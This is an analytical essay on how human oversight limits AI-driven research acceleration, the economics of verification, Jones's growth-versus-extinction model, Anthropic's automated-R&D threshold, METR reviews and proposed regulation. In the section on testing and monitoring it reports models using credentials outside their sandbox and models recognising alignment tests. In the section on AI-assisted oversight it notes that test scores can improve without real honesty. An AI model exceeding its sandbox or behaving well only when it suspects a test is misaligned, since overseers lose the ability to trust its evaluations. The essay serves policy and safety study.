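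### How much oversight slows research

Suppose AI takes over all AI research except oversight, which people insist on doing themselves. If oversight is a share s of research tasks, unlimited AI can multiply effective research labour by at most s^(−1/(1−θ)). The same limit applies to any other tasks people keep. If s is 5%, the limit is about 20 when θ is near 0 and 400 when θ is 0.5.

Whether research grows 20-fold or 400-fold depends on how closely people check the work. In both cases, everyone who used to do research now does oversight, so oversight hours rise 20-fold. With θ near 0, research also grows 20-fold, and each piece gets as much human attention as before. With θ at 0.5, research grows 400-fold, and each piece gets a twentieth as much.

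| θ between oversight and other research | Largest rise in research labour | Human attention per unit of research, compared with before | Gain in the ceiling from cutting oversight from 5% to 4% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 20 times | the same | 25% |
| 0.3 | 72 times | 28% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 400 times | 5% | 56% |

The formula has no term for harm, so poorly checked research counts as a pure gain. A high ceiling could mean that people are approving work they have hardly looked at.

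Even the lowest ceiling in the table allows a fast takeoff. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, 20 times as much research labour would make AI progress about five times as fast, if the rule holds for such a large increase. Oversight would slow a takeoff but probably not prevent it.

The last column shows why competition puts pressure on oversight. A company that cuts oversight gets all of the gain in speed, while much of any added risk falls on other people. The effect is smaller when AI labour is limited, as it is now, but grows as AI gets cheaper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share offering as a plan to have AI improve itself, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. This resembles the horizontal externality between users of a general-purpose technology,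 since each company would like the others to be the ones that give up speed to be careful.

### When checking costs more than doing

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this problem by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but verification depends on human time and experience, so its cost falls much more slowly. These two costs divide tasks into four groups.

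| | People can afford to check the result | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work and nobody checks it properly |
| Hard to automate | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work and rely on judgement |

Catalini and colleagues argue that the top right group is growing. The first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Longer and more consequential tasks are harder to check, but competition still pushes firms to hand them to AI.

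For example, suppose an AI system gets one job in ten wrong, and each mistake does $500 of damage, of which the firm using the system bears $200. A check costs $30 and catches every mistake. Without checks, the firm loses an average of $20 per job, so it saves $10 by skipping them. But total damage averages $50 per job, so checking would save society $20 per job. If AI gets cheaper, these numbers stay the same, but the firm does many more unchecked jobs.

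Catalini and colleagues call this hidden damage a "Trojan Horse" externality and want the law to make firms liable for it. If the firm in the example had to pay the full $500, it would check every job. Liability works less well for a catastrophe. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so its owners would still ignore part of the risk.

They also expect a shortage of people who can do the checking. Programmers and lawyers learn to spot mistakes partly by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI is taking over that work. Experienced staff are also recording what they know in a form that helps train their replacements. If this is right, the last 5% of research tasks could become steadily harder to staff.

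The argument depends heavily on verification staying expensive, which MIT Sloan describes as a "stubborn plateau". The review delays that Chen and Stratton found in software firms support this. But computers can check a formal mathematical proof of any length, and automatic tests can catch many faults in code. It is harder to check safety judgements and research plans, which Kinniment and colleagues also found hard to score. AI companies will probably automate the easily checked parts of research first and leave people with the parts where mistakes are hardest to see.

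### AI that helps with oversight

If human attention is scarce, AI could do some of the checking. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes a related experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, including privacy violations. Claude took them one at a time, searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained the models itself. In all ten cases, it improved the models' scores on the relevant tests without making them less capable.

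This is good evidence that AI can do safety research when there is a score to improve. It is weaker evidence that the resulting models are safe, because a model can do better on a test of deception without being more honest in general. Anthropic itself says that measuring the success of this research is "enormously challenging".

Catalini and colleagues object that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check. Suppose one AI checker catches 90 of the 100 mistakes in a batch of work. A second checker that fails for unrelated reasons might catch nine of the remaining ten, but one with the same weaknesses as the first might catch only two. A company that assumed the two checkers were independent would then expect one mistake to remain when there were eight. People share blind spots too, but copies of one model are likely to share more.

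The 2026 evidence on testing and monitoring is mixed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around its models. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside those barriers in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company thinks.

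Better AI checkers would also reduce the delay that oversight causes. If AI took over four fifths of oversight, the human share of research tasks would fall from 5% to 1%, and the ceiling with θ at 0.5 would rise from 400 to 10,000. This would be a benefit if the checkers caught what people would have caught; otherwise, research would go much faster with less protection than its managers believed.

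### Weighing growth against catastrophe

Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk faster growth would be worth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year, but each year of using it also brings a probability δ that everyone dies. People can stop using AI after T years, and they choose the T that makes expected welfare as large as possible:

e^(−δT) · u(c), where c = e^(gT)

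The first part is the chance of surviving, and u(c) is the welfare people get from consumption c, which starts at 1. Jones uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where ū sets the value of being alive and γ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, log c replaces the second term. Another year of AI adds g · c · u′(c) to welfare, where u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption, and costs δ · u(c) in lost chances of survival. People should therefore stop when

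u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones initially sets it at 6, based on how much Americans pay to avoid risks to their lives.

Suppose g is 10%, δ is 1% and γ is 2. Welfare is then 7 − 1/c, and the left side is 7c − 1, which equals g/δ, or 10, when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Under these assumptions, people would do best to use AI for about four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer and carry a 4.4% chance of extinction. This result depends heavily on γ.

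| Risk aversion, γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

With γ at 2, welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become, so even unlimited wealth would not justify an extinction risk above one in seven. With γ at 1, welfare has no upper limit, so a large enough gain could justify almost any risk. Explosive growth is a strong argument for taking risks only if people keep valuing greater wealth.

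Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also cures diseases. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and dying of cancer is as bad for the person who dies as dying in an AI catastrophe.

The model can also show when careful oversight is worth the slower growth it may bring. Suppose oversight halves the yearly risk, to 0.5%, but slows growth from 10% to 8%. With γ at 2, people would use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5 and end up 2.4 times as rich. Their total risk would be slightly higher, at 5.4%, but their expected gain from AI would be almost three times as large.

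If oversight instead halved both growth and the yearly risk, g/δ would stay at 10. People would stop at the same level of consumption after running the same total risk, but would take twice as long to get there. In this model, slowing AI helps only if it reduces the yearly risk by a larger proportion than it reduces growth. Much of the disagreement about slowing down is about whether extra time would reduce the risk that much.

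Nobody knows the value of δ, and it probably varies from year to year. The danger might be concentrated in the few months when AI first takes over its own development, in which case a short delay then could be worth far more than a generally slower pace.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in 2020 in response to a pandemic that threatened to kill about 0.3% of its people. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce that risk could be justified, even without counting future generations, though this depends on how effective the spending is.

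### What could serve as an early warning

GDP would be a poor warning of a takeoff, because AI's capabilities could advance long before its economic effects appear. The share of research that AI does should give an earlier signal. Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth, which requires a sum to exceed 1, suggests which kinds of research to watch.

If AI did 26% of software research, Anthropic's figure for the work its systems did on their own in August 2026, that would contribute 0.26 to the sum. If AI also did 10% of chip research, which counts five times as much, the sum would rise to 0.76. A regulator watching only AI companies could therefore miss the larger contribution, which comes from chip research. The sum is only a rough guide, since bottlenecks would raise the threshold and companies could count automated work in different ways.

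A measure of human review per AI experiment would also be useful, because the automation share alone would not show a twentyfold fall in review, as in the illustration with θ at 0.5. If review per experiment held steady as automation rose, people would still be keeping up.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic already uses a measure of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls voluntary, includes a threshold for automated AI research. According to Zinner, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before.

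The doubling is in the pace at which the models improve, not in researchers' productivity. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing or expecting such a doubling.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

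In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

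METR (2026) had criticized the previous report, from February, more strongly, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because other evidence had since shown that the model could not do such research alone.

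On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one covers a single model and the later one covers where the company's research is heading. Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic was past the threshold.

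It makes sense for a warning to take expectations into account, because benchmark results show only what earlier research achieved, and a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders can check an observed trend more easily than a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

The company also writes its own threshold. Three new versions of the policy took effect between late April and early July 2026, and the August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes. Revising a threshold as people learn more is reasonable, but it makes the threshold a weaker constraint.

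Meeting the threshold leads mainly to more scrutiny. Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and by AI systems. It also plans more security research, more thorough tests of its models, and further risk reports with outside review. None of these measures limits how fast capabilities grow. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

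### Assessors inside the companies

Outside reviewers used to depend more on what a company chose to give them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing, but it did not, and it removed nothing.

The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can remove narrow pieces of confidential information. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently,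 though OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for delays.

When METR studied Anthropic's research with inside access, it found an acceleration that was much harder to see from outside, but Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement. Keeping the details from rivals makes sense if speed is dangerous, but a regulator could see the unredacted evidence in private.

The comparison with banks is also imperfect because bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only report what it finds. Mowshowitz wants Congress to use its legal powers to obtain METR's full report from Anthropic.

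### Legal powers over the pace

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule that applied only at release would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research, and the feedback between AI and AI research begins with that internal use.

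The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI were progressing twice as fast as before, it would advance as much in those 18 months as it used to in three years.

A limit on pace also needs a reliable way to measure pace. If the law allowed 1.5 times the old pace, a company and its regulator could look at the same scores and disagree about whether the company had broken the limit, since METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Computing power is easier to count, so a regulator might instead limit how much companies use for research. But better software would gradually weaken such a limit, because each experiment would need less computing power.

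### Whether to slow down

Mowshowitz argues for slowing down because AI may soon take over its own development. If that happens as quickly as current trends suggest, he expects it to end badly, quite possibly with everyone's death. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. A less pessimistic person could still favour a slowdown, because the possible harm is permanent and most of the benefits would still be available later. In Jones's model, when γ is 2 or more, it is worth giving up a great deal of extra wealth to avoid even a few percentage points of extinction risk.

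Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself has suggested a slowdown might help societies deal with AI's effects, if other developers around the world agreed and someone could enforce it. Critics have long accused the company of advertising its products by describing them as dangerous, which is a reason to check its claims. However, METR's findings give the concern some independent support.

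A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. An agreement to slow down together would largely avoid this if rivals could verify compliance, but verification is difficult when much of the progress comes from software that a company can develop in private.

Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI would have produced new treatments. How many more depends on what slows down. If clinical trials are the main bottleneck in medicine, a year's pause in AI research would delay new drugs by less than a year, and existing AI systems could continue to help find them. A pause could also delay better tools for oversight, unless safety research continued.

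A pause in software research could be less useful than it looks if the stock of chips keeps growing. If the research stopped for 20 months while the stock doubled every ten months, researchers would resume with four times as many chips, and a software explosion could then start faster. A longer pause would have to limit chips as well, and so involve the few companies that make them.

Governments can prepare to slow AI before deciding whether to slow it. They can collect automation figures, put examiners with legal authority inside AI companies, and agree with other countries on what each side could inspect. Preparing costs much less than a pause, but it has to start early, because a power that takes 18 months to set up is of little use against an acceleration that companies recognise only afterwards.
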